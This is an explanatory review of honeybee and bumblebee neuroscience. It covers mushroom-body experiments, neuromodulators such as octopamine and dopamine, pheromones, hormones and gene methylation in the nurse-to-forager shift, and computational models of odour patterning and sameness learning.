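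The dose also matters. In pilot tests, bees learned a simple discrimination normally with a picrotoxin concentration of 1 micromolar in the calyces, did not learn it at 100, and were in between at 10. Boitard and colleagues chose 5. A high enough dose therefore blocks even simple learning, so it remains possible that ambiguous tasks fail at lower doses partly because they are harder. Testing bees on an equally hard task with no ambiguity, such as telling apart two very similar odours, would help to separate the effects of difficulty and ambiguity.

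*Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* used a computer model to simulate an odour pathway outside the mushroom bodies. The model solved positive patterning but not negative patterning, whereas real bees with anaesthetised mushroom bodies failed at both. Either the bee uses its mushroom bodies for positive patterning even though a simpler circuit could handle it, or the model's pathway is more capable than the bee's.

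### The missing experiments on sameness and number

Patterning and reversal are the most demanding tasks for which researchers have identified a necessary part of the honeybee brain. No comparable experiment seems to have identified a part that bees need for the concepts of sameness, number or zero. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* covers both neural and behavioural research, but its account of rules and numbers includes only behavioural evidence.

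Procaine and picrotoxin are hard to use in studies of matching and number comparison, mostly for practical reasons. Experiments with these drugs need a bee that sits still and learns within an hour or two, but a bee matches samples and compares numbers of shapes while flying freely between displays, and it needs many hours of training. The results for odours cannot simply replace the missing results for these tasks. Learning that the mixture AB differs from A and B concerns particular odours, whereas a bee that has learned to match can apply the rule to stimuli it has never met.

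Visual categorization has at least a plausible mechanism. Researchers recording from the optic lobes have found neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. A bee trained on many different gratings that all slope the same way could strengthen the link between those neurons and sugar, and would then choose a new grating with the same slope. The bee could do this by simple association, without learning a rule about relations. Nobody has found comparable neurons that detect sameness.

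Virtual reality may let researchers record from or silence parts of a bee's brain while it performs a visual task. Researchers tether a bee above a lightweight ball that floats on a cushion of air, and project a scene that moves as the bee walks. Bees have learned to distinguish colours and shapes in this apparatus. If they can also learn to match a sample there, a researcher could silence the mushroom bodies and compare the effect on matching with the effect on an equally long visual task that doesn't depend on a relation between stimuli.

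### Larger versions of ancient circuits

Lars Chittka and Stanley Heinze, who studies insect navigation at Lund University in Sweden, proposed in *Science* on 19 November 2026 that the abilities of bumblebees could have evolved through changes to circuits that insects already had. SciTechDaily's *Bumblebees May Hold the Secret to How Intelligence Evolved* (2026) quotes their view that these abilities "may not have required them to evolve entirely new neural algorithms". The clearest example of such a change is in the mushroom body, where a bumblebee has about 50 times as many Kenyon cells as a fruit fly.

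A bumblebee's whole brain has only about seven times as many neurons as a fly's, so the growth is concentrated in the Kenyon cells. Having more of these cells gives the output neurons more connections to adjust, so the animal can store more associations before they interfere with each other. The extra cells do not, on their own, make each stimulus stand out more.

According to Nautilus' *The Small But Mighty Brains of Bumblebees* (2026), Chittka and Heinze point to other factors as well as size. They suggest that the larger mushroom body may have acquired circuits that can recover a whole memory from a part of it, like those of the hippocampus, a memory region in mammals. They also cite additional wiring for navigation and a more elaborate system of neuromodulators. It is still unclear whether the decisive changes were new wiring or a gradual increase in computing capacity.

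Comparisons between species support the idea in part. *Rapid expansion and visual specialisation of learning and memory centres* describes using coloured feeders to test two related butterfly species, *Dryas iulia*, which has small mushroom bodies, and *Heliconius erato*, which has large ones. Both learned positive patterning, but *Heliconius* was more accurate after training. The species differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

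Devaud and colleagues described the honeybee in 2015 as the only insect known to solve problems such as negative patterning. Durrieu, Wystrach and colleagues (2020) then reported in *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations* that flies can learn negative patterning too. The ability that researchers have tied most firmly to the bee's mushroom bodies therefore does not require a large number of Kenyon cells. That fits the claim that the basic circuit is ancient, but the enlargement of the bee's mushroom bodies would then have to explain something else, such as how much a bee can remember or how accurately it chooses.

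Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, would allow a much closer comparison. FlyWire, an online mapping project, has a diagram of an adult female fruit fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. AI software traced the neurons through images of the brain, and people checked the result. A newer, larger diagram of a male fly also covers the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

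SciTechDaily reports that teams are working on connectomes for several bee species. The honeybee brain is usually said to have about a million neurons, about seven times as many as the female fly's, but a hand count put the number at 810,000, or about six times as many. At the fly's ratio of about 360 synapses per neuron, a honeybee connectome would contain between 290 and 360 million synapses. It should show whether A3v neurons inhibit all the Kenyon cells together or particular groups of them, which experiments with injected drugs cannot determine. It will not show how strong each synapse was or which neuromodulators were acting on it.

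## Chemical signalling: amines, peptides, hormones and pheromones

A wiring diagram shows where neurons make contact, but a bee's behaviour also depends on chemicals that act well beyond a single contact. Discussions of these chemicals often conflate neuromodulators, which neurons release, with non-neural signals, which work differently. One neuron with long branches can release octopamine or dopamine across much of the brain and change how thousands of other cells respond or learn. Octopamine and dopamine are amines, small molecules that cells make from amino acids. Other neuromodulators are peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Non-neural signals include hormones that glands release into the blood, pheromones from other bees, and changes in which genes a cell uses.

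The boundary is somewhat blurred. *Distribution of the Octopamine Receptor AmOA1 in the Honey Bee Brain* describes octopamine as both a hormone and a neuromodulator, and a pheromone may act through smell, in which case neurons carry the signal from the antenna onward. These chemical signals act over periods from less than a second to several weeks, and can change what a bee learns, how much it wants food, or which job it does in the colony.

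### A neuron that can replace sugar

When sugar touches a honeybee's antennae or tongue, a neuron called VUMmx1 fires a long train of impulses and releases octopamine. Its cell body lies in the subesophageal ganglion, the first part of the brain to receive taste signals. *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain* (Menzel, 2022) reports that the neuron branches into the antennal lobes, the lips of the mushroom bodies and the lateral horns on both sides of the brain. Odour signals reach the same three regions, so the neuron is well placed to link an odour with a reward.

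Hammer (1993), in *An identified neuron mediates the unconditioned stimulus in associative olfactory learning*, tested whether the firing of the neuron VUMmx1 can replace sugar when a bee learns an odour. He gave restrained bees an odour without sugar and used an electrode to make VUMmx1 fire. The bees later responded to the odour as if it had predicted sugar when the firing had followed the odour, but not when it had come first.

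*Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* notes that octopamine also makes bees more responsive to sugar and to odours in general. This effect cannot explain the learning, because the odour and the stimulation were the same in both orders. Bees may still learn something from the reversed order. *Short- and long-term memories formed upon backward conditioning in honeybees* looks for such hidden learning by training bees in reverse and then measuring how quickly they learn that the same odour predicts sugar.

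Hammer's experiment is strong causal evidence that the firing of one neuron, VUMmx1, is enough to teach a bee that an odour is good. It does not show that the bee needs VUMmx1 when it learns from real sugar. Nine similar neurons have cell bodies in the same ganglion, and five of them reach the same regions as VUMmx1.

The experiment also did not show which chemical produced the effect. Neurons make octopamine from tyramine, a related amine, and VUMmx1 probably releases both. In *Multiple Sites of Associative Odor Learning as Revealed by Local Brain Microinjections*, Hammer and Menzel (1998) therefore injected octopamine itself into one brain region at a time and paired each injection with an odour.

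| Site of injection | Response to the odour during training | Lasting response afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Antennal lobe | Increased | Yes |
| Input region of the mushroom body | No increase | Yes |
| Lateral protocerebral lobe, which includes the lateral horn | No increase | No |

Octopamine in the mushroom bodies produced a memory that appeared only after training had ended. Hammer and Menzel concluded that the antennal lobes and mushroom bodies are at least partly independent sites of learning, which fits the older finding that chilling each one disrupts a new memory at a different time. When later researchers blocked octopamine signalling, either with drugs or by suppressing the gene for one of its receptors, bees failed to learn that an odour predicted sugar. Octopamine therefore seems to be both necessary and sufficient for learning, at least in this task.

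These chemicals can signal different things in different insects. In fruit flies, according to Menzel, dopamine neurons signal both reward and punishment to the mushroom bodies, and some octopamine neurons act by exciting dopamine neurons. Blocking dopamine receptors prevents honeybees from learning that an odour predicts an electric shock, but blocking octopamine receptors does not.

### A learning rule with three factors

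Octopamine from VUMmx1 reaches a great many synapses at once, yet the bee learns about one odour and not about every odour it knows. A three-factor learning rule can explain this. Under such a rule, a connection changes only when activity on both sides coincides with a third signal, usually a neuromodulator:

Δw = η · x · y · m

Here Δw is the change in the connection's strength, x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, m is the amount of neuromodulator and η is the learning rate. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.30 and the learning rate is 0.1. An odour makes the sending neuron fully active (x = 1) and the receiving neuron half active (y = 0.5), and then sugar releases octopamine (m = 0.8). The change is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the new strength is 0.34.

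A neighbouring connection that carries a different odour receives the same octopamine, but its x is zero, so it does not change. No connection changes if the bee smells the odour without sugar, because m is then zero. The rule can also explain why training fails when the sugar comes before the odour. If the octopamine has gone by the time the odour arrives, x and m are never high together. When the odour ends before the sugar comes, however, the rule works only if the synapse keeps some trace of its recent activity.

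Backpropagation, the method for training deep networks, computes a separate correction for every weight, whereas a three-factor rule needs only one broadcast signal, which each synapse can combine with local activity. The anatomy of the honeybee's mushroom body suits such a rule. Menzel describes branches of the VUM neurons in the lip that run past each contact between a projection neuron and the Kenyon cells. This evidence is only anatomical, so to confirm the rule, researchers would have to control all three factors at the same synapse and measure how its strength changes.

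### Learning from surprise

A bee learns little from sugar it already expects. Menzel reports that the neuron VUMmx1 comes to respond to an odour that has predicted sugar, and then responds less to the sugar itself. Both changes suggest that the neuron signals a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Dopamine neurons in mammals respond in much the same way.

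*Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1993) turned this idea into a model of foraging and tested it against Leslie Real's experiments, in which bumblebees collected nectar from blue and yellow artificial flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty, so they also averaged 2. The bumblebees still made 85 per cent of their visits to blue flowers.

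In the model, each colour has a weight w, which represents the reward the bee expects from it. After each visit,

δ = r − w and w_new = w + λ · δ

where r is the reward signal from the nectar, δ is the prediction error and λ is the learning rate. The bee then chooses yellow with probability

P(yellow) = e^(μ·w_Y) / (e^(μ·w_Y) + e^(μ·w_B))

where w_Y and w_B are the weights for yellow and blue, and a larger μ makes the bee follow the higher weight more strictly.

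Suppose both weights start at 0.5, λ is 0.9 and μ is 4. The bee is then equally likely to choose either colour. It tries a yellow flower and finds it empty. The error is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the weight for yellow falls by 0.45 to 0.05, and the chance that the bee chooses yellow next falls from 50 to 14 per cent. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight would have fallen only to 0.45 and the chance to 45 per cent.

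Only the high learning rate matched the bumblebees. At λ = 0.9, the model made 83 per cent of its visits to blue. When the experimenters swapped the two kinds of flower, making yellow the reliable colour, visits to blue dropped to 23 per cent for the bees and 20 per cent for the model. Montague and colleagues concluded that the bees rely mainly on their last few flowers. This rule lets them adjust quickly but gives them a short memory.

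The error can be negative, so the model also lowers a weight when a flower gives less reward than predicted. Sejnowski, Dayan and Montague point out in *Predictive Hebbian Learning* that this makes the signal more powerful than a neuromodulator that only switches learning on and off. A neuron could signal a negative error by firing less than usual.

The best-known version of the model appeared in *Nature* in 1995. *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002) describes how that version added flight. A simulated bee descends over a field of coloured flowers and responds to changes in how much of its view each colour fills. A single unit, modelled on VUMmx1, computes the prediction error. The bee is likely to keep its course when this value is high and turns at random when it is low. The same signal also drives learning after the bee lands.

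Niv and colleagues object that the designers of the 1995 model chose its learning rule by hand. The model also converts nectar into reward along a curve that levels off, so that 6 microlitres count for less than three times as much as 2. This alone would make the unreliable yellow flowers less attractive. Niv and colleagues removed the curve and let the learning rule evolve. They gave each of 100 simulated bees 28 genes, which set its connections and how these changed with experience. For 500 generations, they bred from the bees that gathered the most nectar. Midway through each bee's life, the better flower colour became the worse one.

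Five of ten runs produced bees that learned. In all five, the connections for changes in colour could be modified only when the reward neuron was active, so selection had produced a rule in which a third signal controls learning. The evolved bees also preferred reliable flowers, even though reward now rose in proportion to nectar. A fast learner gives great weight to its last visit, and most visits to an unreliable flower are disappointing. After a disappointing visit, the bee stays away and has little chance to correct its low estimate of the flower.

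The bumblebees' caution does not confirm the levelling curve, because fast learning produces the same preference without it. The close match between 85 and 83 per cent shows only that a prediction-error signal could guide a bee's choices. The model also combines a neuron recorded in honeybees with the behaviour of bumblebees, and the published comparison averages over only five bumblebees.

### Measuring four amines while a bee learns

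When Montague built these models, nobody could track amines in a bee's brain from moment to moment. Virginia Tech's *What can honey bee brain chemistry teach us about human learning?* describes how he later developed a way to track them with electrodes in people undergoing brain surgery for Parkinson's disease. Brian Smith of Arizona State University then asked whether the electrodes would work in a bee.

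In *Octopamine and tyramine dynamics predict learning rate phenotypes during associative conditioning*, Sands, Lei and colleagues (2026) placed a fine carbon fibre in the antennal lobe of each of 18 restrained honeybees. They swept the voltage on the fibre up and down ten times a second and recorded the resulting current. Each amine affects the current slightly differently. The team trained a deep network on known concentrations in a dish, then used it to estimate the bees' levels of octopamine, tyramine, dopamine and serotonin from the current.

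Each bee first smelled an odour without sugar, then received up to 12 pairings of that odour with sugar. Ten bees learned after three to eight pairings, and eight never did. Among the ten learners, a bee learned quickly if the difference between its octopamine and tyramine (octopamine minus tyramine) rose early and strongly when it first smelled the odour. Dopamine minus serotonin did not predict how quickly a bee learned. The difference between octopamine and tyramine stayed positive until the bee first responded to the odour alone, then became negative. Sands and colleagues suggest that this change may limit further learning.

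The team took the measurement before giving the bees any sugar, so training cannot have caused the differences between them. But the team did not raise or lower any amine, so something else, such as age or alertness, may have caused both the chemical pattern and the fast learning. Ten bees is also a small sample for a correlation.

The comparison between learners and non-learners has a further weakness, because the proportion of bees that learned differed between the two laboratories. Five of six bees tested in Virginia learned, compared with five of twelve in Arizona. Any difference between the laboratories in the bees, equipment or surgery could therefore appear as a chemical difference between learners and non-learners.

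Virginia Tech presents the experiment as building on the 1995 model, but it did not test the model's main prediction, that the signal moves from the sugar to the odour as the bee learns. The sugar arrived about one second after the odour began, and the main measure added up each chemical over the odour's full four seconds, so it combined the responses to the odour and the sugar. Sands and colleagues say they cannot yet tell which amine or combination of amines represents the reward. They propose experiments with surprising and missing rewards, which would test directly for a prediction error.

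### Dopamine and peptides in the search for food

Learning that a flower has nectar is different from wanting to collect it. In mammals, separate brain systems support the drive to seek a reward and the pleasure of consuming it. *When the society dictates food search* (Carvalho da Silva, Bestea and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that dopamine supports this drive in honeybees, in addition to its role in learning about shocks.

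In 2022 Jingnan Huang, Martin Giurfa and co-workers measured dopamine in the brains of foragers caught at different stages of a trip. Levels were high in bees leaving the hive and arriving at a known feeder, low after feeding and on the way home, and high again in bees dancing to direct others to the feeder. Flying cannot account for this pattern, because bees fly home as well as out.

The measurement requires removing the brain, so each bee provides only one value and the pattern comes from comparing different bees. The causal evidence comes from drug experiments, in which blocking dopamine reduced foraging, while raising it made partly fed bees respond to sugar again and improved their learning and memory. Dopamine therefore changes how much a bee wants food and also how well it learns about food, either through this change in appetite or separately.

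Bad experiences have the opposite effect. Carvalho da Silva and colleagues describe honeybees that met predatory hornets at a feeder and, after returning home, used a stop signal to interrupt nestmates dancing for the same feeder. The signallers had low dopamine, and so did the receivers, although the receivers had not met a hornet. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a signal between bees can quickly change the chemistry of the receiver's brain.

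In another experiment, foragers drank sugar solution containing either octopamine or dopamine. They could return to a familiar feeder or follow dances to an unfamiliar one. Octopamine made them pay less attention to the dances and return to the familiar feeder, while dopamine made them pay more attention to the dances. A bee's choice between its own memory and a nestmate's dance therefore depends partly on brain chemistry. But a drug in food reaches the whole body, so the experiment does not show where in the brain each amine acted.

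Peptides can alter a bee's appetite without changing how much food is in its body. In one study that Carvalho da Silva and colleagues review, researchers applied short neuropeptide F to the thorax of partly fed foragers. The bees drank as much sugar solution as starved bees and extended their tongues just as readily. The peptide did not change how they responded to electric shocks or heat, so it had not made them more reactive in general.

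The researchers also filmed the projection neurons of the odour pathway. Feeding a bee weakened these neurons' response to odours, and the peptide restored it to the level of a starved bee. In a separate experiment in a small maze, partly fed bees given the peptide learned to tell yellow from blue even better than starved bees. The evidence is causal and links a change in appetite to a change in how the brain responds to smells. However, the researchers used an artificial dose, and a complete case would also show that blocking the natural peptide makes bees lose their appetite.

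Experiments on a second group of peptides, the tachykinins, come closer to that standard because researchers both strengthened and weakened the signal. Injecting one of these peptides made foragers less responsive to sugar, and suppressing the gene for its receptor made them more responsive. Neither treatment changed how nurse bees, the young workers that feed larvae, responded to sugar. Instead, the injection made nurses less responsive to larvae, and suppressing the receptor gene made them more responsive. The peptide's effect therefore depends on the job the bee is doing.

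### Optimism-like states in bumblebees

A change in motivation can also affect how an animal interprets an ambiguous cue. In 2016 Clint Perry, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka trained bumblebees to expect sugar at one colour and place, and plain water at another. They then presented an intermediate colour in an intermediate position. Bees that had just drunk an unexpected drop of strong sugar solution flew to this target sooner than bees that had not.

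Psychologists use similar tests with other animals and with people, and take a quick approach as a sign of optimism. In a second experiment, a device briefly trapped each bumblebee as a crab spider might. Bees given the extra sugar went back to foraging sooner. The sugar did not merely make them more inclined to explore. Fluphenazine, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, eliminated the effect of the extra sugar in both experiments.

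The fluphenazine result is causal evidence, though the drug also acts on some other receptors. The sugar drop seems to change what a bee expects or wants for several minutes, without teaching it anything about the ambiguous target. The term "optimism-like" describes the bee's choices, and the experiments do not show whether the bee feels anything.

This state can apparently spread. In a 2025 experiment that SciTechDaily describes, bumblebees that watched a nestmate that had received an unexpected reward showed a similar bias towards ambiguous stimuli. They did so even when a transparent barrier prevented contact and chemical communication, so a pheromone cannot explain the spread.

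The observers may have developed the same internal state, but a simpler explanation is that they took an active nestmate as a sign of food nearby. That would also make them approach an uncertain flower sooner. Giving observers a dopamine blocker would show whether the same chemical system is involved, but the drug could remove the effect under either explanation. A better test of a general state would measure something unrelated to food, such as how soon the observer recovers after being trapped.

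### A pheromone that blocks one kind of learning

A honeybee queen releases a mixture of chemicals, called queen pheromone, from glands near her jaws, and the young workers that groom and feed her are constantly exposed to it. In 2007 Vanina Vergoz, Haley Schreurs and Alison Mercer exposed young workers to this pheromone and then paired an odour with a mild electric shock. Bees normally learn to extend their stings when they smell an odour that has been paired with a shock. The exposed bees did not learn this, but they were as good as other bees at learning that an odour predicted sugar.

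The pheromone removed the bees' ability to learn about one kind of outcome. They still learned normally about sugar, which shows that the pheromone did not damage smell or memory in general. Because the researchers controlled the exposure, this is causal evidence that a non-neural signal affects what a bee learns.

The pheromone appears to work through a neuromodulator. One of its ingredients, homovanillyl alcohol, resembles dopamine, and later experiments showed that it can activate a dopamine receptor. Vergoz and co-workers suggested that blocking aversive learning keeps young workers from developing an aversion to their queen. This would benefit the colony, but they did not test whether workers that can learn about punishment actually avoid her.

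### Hormones and the move from nursing to foraging

Fahrbach and Robinson (1995), in *Behavioral development in the honey bee*, treat a worker's shift from hive tasks to foraging as development that involves learning, because a new forager becomes more efficient at finding nectar and pollen. The timing of this shift is flexible. If a colony loses its foragers, some workers start foraging early, and if it loses its nurses, some foragers go back to feeding larvae.

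Levels of juvenile hormone rise in workers as they get closer to starting foraging. The hormone comes from a pair of glands behind the brain and is named for its role in immature insects. Treating young workers with methoprene, a synthetic substitute, makes them forage earlier. In 2000 Joseph Sullivan, Gene Robinson and co-workers removed the glands from young bees, which then began foraging later than bees that had similar surgery but kept their glands. Giving methoprene to the bees without glands removed the delay. The hormone therefore affects when a bee changes jobs, but a bee can become a forager without it.

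Older bees also delay the start of foraging in young workers through a pheromone, ethyl oleate, which foragers carry in large amounts. Isabelle Leoncini, Yves Le Conte and co-workers identified it in 2004. Young workers therefore start later when the colony has many foragers and earlier when foragers die, without any bee needing to know how many foragers there are.

As workers become foragers, their fat stores shrink and their levels of insulin-like peptides rise. According to Carvalho da Silva and colleagues, injecting insulin makes young honeybees more responsive to odours and sugar but worse at learning, and has the opposite effects in older bees. Insulin-like peptides come from the brain as well as the rest of the body, so they are hard to class as either neural or non-neural signals.

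Octopamine can also affect which job a bee does. In a 2001 experiment, young workers that received it in their food were more likely to start foraging. Octopamine signals a reward within seconds but affects a bee's job over several days, presumably because it acts on different cells and for much longer.

### Gene activity that changes with the job

The gene *foraging* encodes an enzyme that changes how other proteins in the cell work. Fruit fly larvae with one natural version of the gene travel widely for food, while those with another stay close to it. In 2002 Yehuda Ben-Shahar, Gene Robinson and co-workers found that the gene was more active in the brains of forager honeybees than in those of nurses.

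Foragers are usually older than nurses, so age could have explained the difference. The researchers therefore set up colonies of only young bees, in which some workers have to forage early. These young foragers also had higher enzyme activity than nurses of the same age. Treating other young bees with a compound that activates the enzyme made them more likely to forage, while a related compound that acts on a different enzyme did not. This is causal evidence that the enzyme affects which task a bee does, although the treatment also reached tissues outside the brain. The enzyme may do this by making bees more attracted to light, which would lead them out of the hive.

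Cells can also change how they use genes by attaching small chemical tags to DNA, a process called methylation. In 2012 Brian Herb, Gro Amdam, Andrew Feinberg and co-workers compared methylation in the brains of nurses and foragers and found differences at many genes. They then removed the nurses from hives while the foragers were out. When the foragers came back, some took up nursing, and in these bees most of the genes that had differed returned to the nurse pattern.

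A reversal of this kind is better evidence that methylation is linked to a bee's job than a difference between young nurses and older foragers, because the reverted nurses had become older, not younger. But the methylation may have followed the change of job instead of causing it. To find out, researchers would have to alter methylation at particular genes and see whether bees changed jobs. Drugs that block methylation in general make honeybees' long-term memory for odours less specific to the odour they learned. This is causal evidence that methylation affects memory, but not that it controls the division of labour.

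### Whether wiring alone can explain behaviour

A wiring diagram, which shows which neurons contact which, cannot fully explain what a bee does. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the experiment on short neuropeptide F. Researchers measured the same projection neurons before and after feeding the bees and applying the peptide, and the response to an odour depended on both treatments. The experiment was short, which left little time for extensive rewiring.

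Biologists have studied the same principle most thoroughly in crabs. A cluster of about 30 neurons controls the muscles of a crab's stomach, and its wiring is well known. Different neuromodulators make this one circuit produce different rhythms.

Octopamine's effect on a neuron depends on which receptors the neuron has, and a diagram of the bee brain's connections would not show this. *Opposing Actions of Octopamine and Tyramine on Honeybee Vision* lists five honeybee genes for octopamine receptors and two for tyramine receptors. Activating one of the octopamine receptors changes the level of calcium in a cell, while activating others raises or lowers the level of a messenger called cyclic AMP. Two neurons with the same connections could therefore respond to octopamine in opposite ways.

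However, this limitation applies less to neuromodulators than to hormones. VUMmx1 is a neuron with a definite shape, so a connectome would include it. If researchers also recorded which chemical each neuron releases and which receptors it has, they could predict much more about VUMmx1's effects. Juvenile hormone and queen pheromone come from outside the brain, so their levels would still have to be added as inputs.

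Wiring also explains a lot when the animal's state stays the same. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fruit fly's brain from its connectome and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, using the same simple rule for every neuron. The simulation correctly identified many of the neurons that respond to sugar and help the fly extend its proboscis. It did not include hunger or slow neuromodulators, so it could not predict when a fly would taste sugar and ignore it.

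It is hard to separate the effects of wiring and chemistry on behavioural changes that take days. Menzel notes that parts of the honeybee's mushroom bodies grow with age and experience, so a forager's wiring differs from a nurse's. Juvenile hormone or methylation may affect behaviour partly by changing the wiring.

None of this rules out the same behaviour in a network of simple units. The simulated bees that Niv and colleagues evolved needed only four working connections and a reward signal that controlled learning, and they adapted when the flowers changed. Some artificial networks already include modulatory signals. A network with fixed weights and no such signals would lack one of the bee's ways of changing its priorities, but that limitation would come from its particular design.

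The chemical evidence covers only some kinds of flexibility. It explains how a bee can learn from one or a few rewards, abandon a flower that no longer gives a reward, and respond differently to the same sugar or odour depending on its hunger and its job. The experiments described here did not test whether an amine, peptide or hormone helps a honeybee apply a rule such as "choose the same" to new stimuli, or helps a bumblebee use a ball as a step.

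## Computer models: how few neurons each ability needs

Nobody has recorded how a honeybee's brain applies a rule such as "choose the same", but researchers can simulate a circuit based on known parts of the brain and test whether it could apply one. Such a model can show that a certain number of neurons, wired in a certain way, is enough for a task.

### The mixture problem

Negative patterning, in which odours A and B each bring sugar but their mixture AB does not, needs surprisingly little extra wiring. Start with a single output cell that receives input from A through a weight w_A and from B through a weight w_B. Each input is 1 when the odour is present and 0 when it is absent, and the cell responds when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ. The cell must stay silent in clean air, so let θ be positive. The task then requires

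w_A > θ (respond to A)

w_B > θ (respond to B)

w_A + w_B ≤ θ (ignore AB)

Adding the first two lines gives w_A + w_B > 2θ. Since θ is positive, the sum must also exceed θ, which contradicts the third line. No training procedure can find suitable weights, because none exist. A cell with a threshold of −1.5 and two weights of −1 would meet all three conditions, but it would also respond to clean air.

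An additional cell, M, sums the two inputs and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only for the mixture. The output cell has a threshold of 0.5, with weights of 1 from A and B and −2 from M.

| Smell | From A | From B | From M | Total | Output responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| AB | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | No |

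This works only if M already exists, and a bee cannot know in advance which mixtures will matter. A hundred inputs can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so a separate cell for each would require 166,650 cells. A large population of randomly connected cells can do the job with fewer. Suppose a Kenyon cell receives input from ten projection neurons, that odour A activates three of them and odour B four others, and that the cell needs five active inputs to fire. It will respond to AB but to neither odour alone, even though its connections are random. Among thousands of Kenyon cells, some are likely to respond this way to almost any pair of odours. The bee then only has to learn which cells' firing predicts sugar.

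### Odour learning with 4,000 Kenyon cells

*A Simple Computational Model of the Bee Mushroom Body* (Peng and Chittka, 2017) applies this idea in a network of 100 projection neurons, 4,000 Kenyon cells and two output neurons. Each Kenyon cell receives input from 5 to 15 randomly chosen projection neurons, as in fruit flies. For any odour, the program allows only the 200 Kenyon cells (5 per cent) with the strongest input to fire. In a bee, inhibitory feedback probably limits firing in this way. A more realistic simulation with a feedback neuron selected almost exactly the same cells.

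The limit of 200 also helps with patterning. During the mixture AB, cells that receive input from both odours displace some of the cells that fired for A alone, so A, B and AB each activate some cells that the others do not.

One output neuron learns about reward and the other about punishment. Every connection to them starts with a strength of 0.2, so the model has no preference. Each time an odour brings sugar, the connections from its active Kenyon cells to the reward output weaken by 0.006. Weakening may seem backwards, but some output neurons in bees, flies and locusts do respond less to an odour after it has predicted food. The model treats these neurons as a brake on behaviour and calculates

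preference = (P − R) / R₀ × 100%

where R and P are the responses of the reward and punishment outputs, and R₀ is the response before training.

Five rewarded trials lower each connection from 0.2 to 0.17. If the same 200 cells fire every time, R falls from 40 to 34 while P stays at 40, and the preference is 15 per cent. A new odour that activates half of those cells gets a preference of 7.5 per cent without any training, so the model generalises to similar odours.

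The network also shows an effect called peak shift. When honeybees find sugar with one odour and punishment with a similar one, they respond most strongly to a new odour that differs from the punished one slightly more than the rewarded odour does. Peng and Chittka arranged 100 artificial odours in a line, so that neighbours activated nearly the same projection neurons, then rewarded number 51 and punished number 65. The network's strongest preference was for an odour numbered below 51. Odours there activate many of the same cells as the rewarded odour and fewer of the same cells as the punished one. The network produces peak shift without representing any relationship between stimuli, although some researchers had interpreted the effect as learning about such a relationship.

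The same settings produced both positive and negative patterning after 20 training trials, whether or not the two odours activated some of the same projection neurons. When Peng and Chittka let more Kenyon cells fire, the pattern for the mixture AB became more like the patterns for A and B, and the model distinguished them less well. This may be why honeybees fail at patterning when a drug blocks inhibition in the input region of the mushroom bodies.

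The model also adjusts the connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells. When these connections were fixed, peak shift almost disappeared and patterning improved slightly. Kenyon cells that each sampled about half the projection neurons strengthened peak shift but weakened patterning. A bee therefore faces a trade-off between treating similar odours alike and telling them apart. Honeybees have two classes of Kenyon cell, and Peng and Chittka suggest that this mixture lets them do both to some extent.

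The model matches real bees mainly in the pattern of its results. Its preference has its own scale and does not predict what percentage of bees will extend their tongues. Its statistical tests also mean less than tests on animals would, since a programmer can add virtual bees until a tiny difference becomes significant. It is more persuasive that the model reproduced several kinds of learning with one set of parameter values, which came from anatomy where possible and were not tuned to each task.

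### Sameness and difference

Cells tuned to particular mixtures cannot explain how honeybees match samples they have never encountered. Cope and colleagues proposed a model based on recordings in honeybees, whose Kenyon cells respond up to 50 per cent less when a stimulus is repeated. The total activity of these cells therefore indicates, for any stimulus, whether it is new.

The full model has 144 input neurons, 5,000 Kenyon cells, six inhibitory neurons and eight output neurons divided between "go" and "no go". A simulated bee sees the sample at the entrance to a Y-maze. If it meets the same stimulus in an arm, the program multiplies the Kenyon cells' output by 0.7. The inhibitory neurons add up the activity of all the Kenyon cells, and their threshold is so high that only a new stimulus activates them. For example, if a new stimulus produced a total of 100, a repeated one would produce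 70, and a threshold of 85 would separate the two.

Learning changes how strongly the inhibitory neurons suppress the output neurons:

Δw = −λ · (R − R_b) · x · y

Here R is 1 if the bee receives sugar and 0 otherwise, R_b is a baseline of 2/3, λ is a learning rate of 0.03, and x and y are 1 when the sending and receiving neurons are active. This is a three-factor rule, with reward as the third factor.

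If the task is to match the sample and the bee chooses the different display, it gets no sugar, and the inhibition of "go" grows by 0.03 × 2/3 = 0.02. This makes the bee less likely to enter an arm with something new in it. If the task is to choose the different display, the bee gets sugar for the same choice, and the inhibition shrinks by 0.03 × 1/3 = 0.01. When the bee chooses the matching display, the inhibitory neurons are silent and their connections do not change, so the circuit learns to match from its errors and to choose the different display from its successes.

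The rule transfers to new stimuli because the inhibitory neurons respond to the total activity of the Kenyon cells, regardless of which ones fired. When Cope and colleagues prevented these neurons' connections from changing, transfer disappeared. The model could still learn about the training stimuli through the ordinary connections from the Kenyon cells, but this learning did not carry over to new stimuli.

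In simulations with up to 360 model bees, each with different random wiring, learning over 60 trials and performance in the transfer tests resembled those of the honeybees in the 2001 experiment. Cope's model learned at a more realistic pace than an earlier network built for robots, which learned to match in three trials, much faster than a honeybee can. With the same settings, Cope's model also learned single odours, reversed a discrimination and solved both kinds of patterning.

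The timing fits less well, because the weakened response of the Kenyon cells lasts several minutes, whereas honeybees forget the sample within about five seconds. Either something else limits their memory, or they don't use the weakened response to remember the sample. The model also predicts that a bee should begin training with a slight preference for the display that differs from the sample. Cope and colleagues see signs of this in the honeybee data, but Giurfa describes the first choices in some of these tasks as random. Recording the first few choices of many bees could show whether the preference exists.

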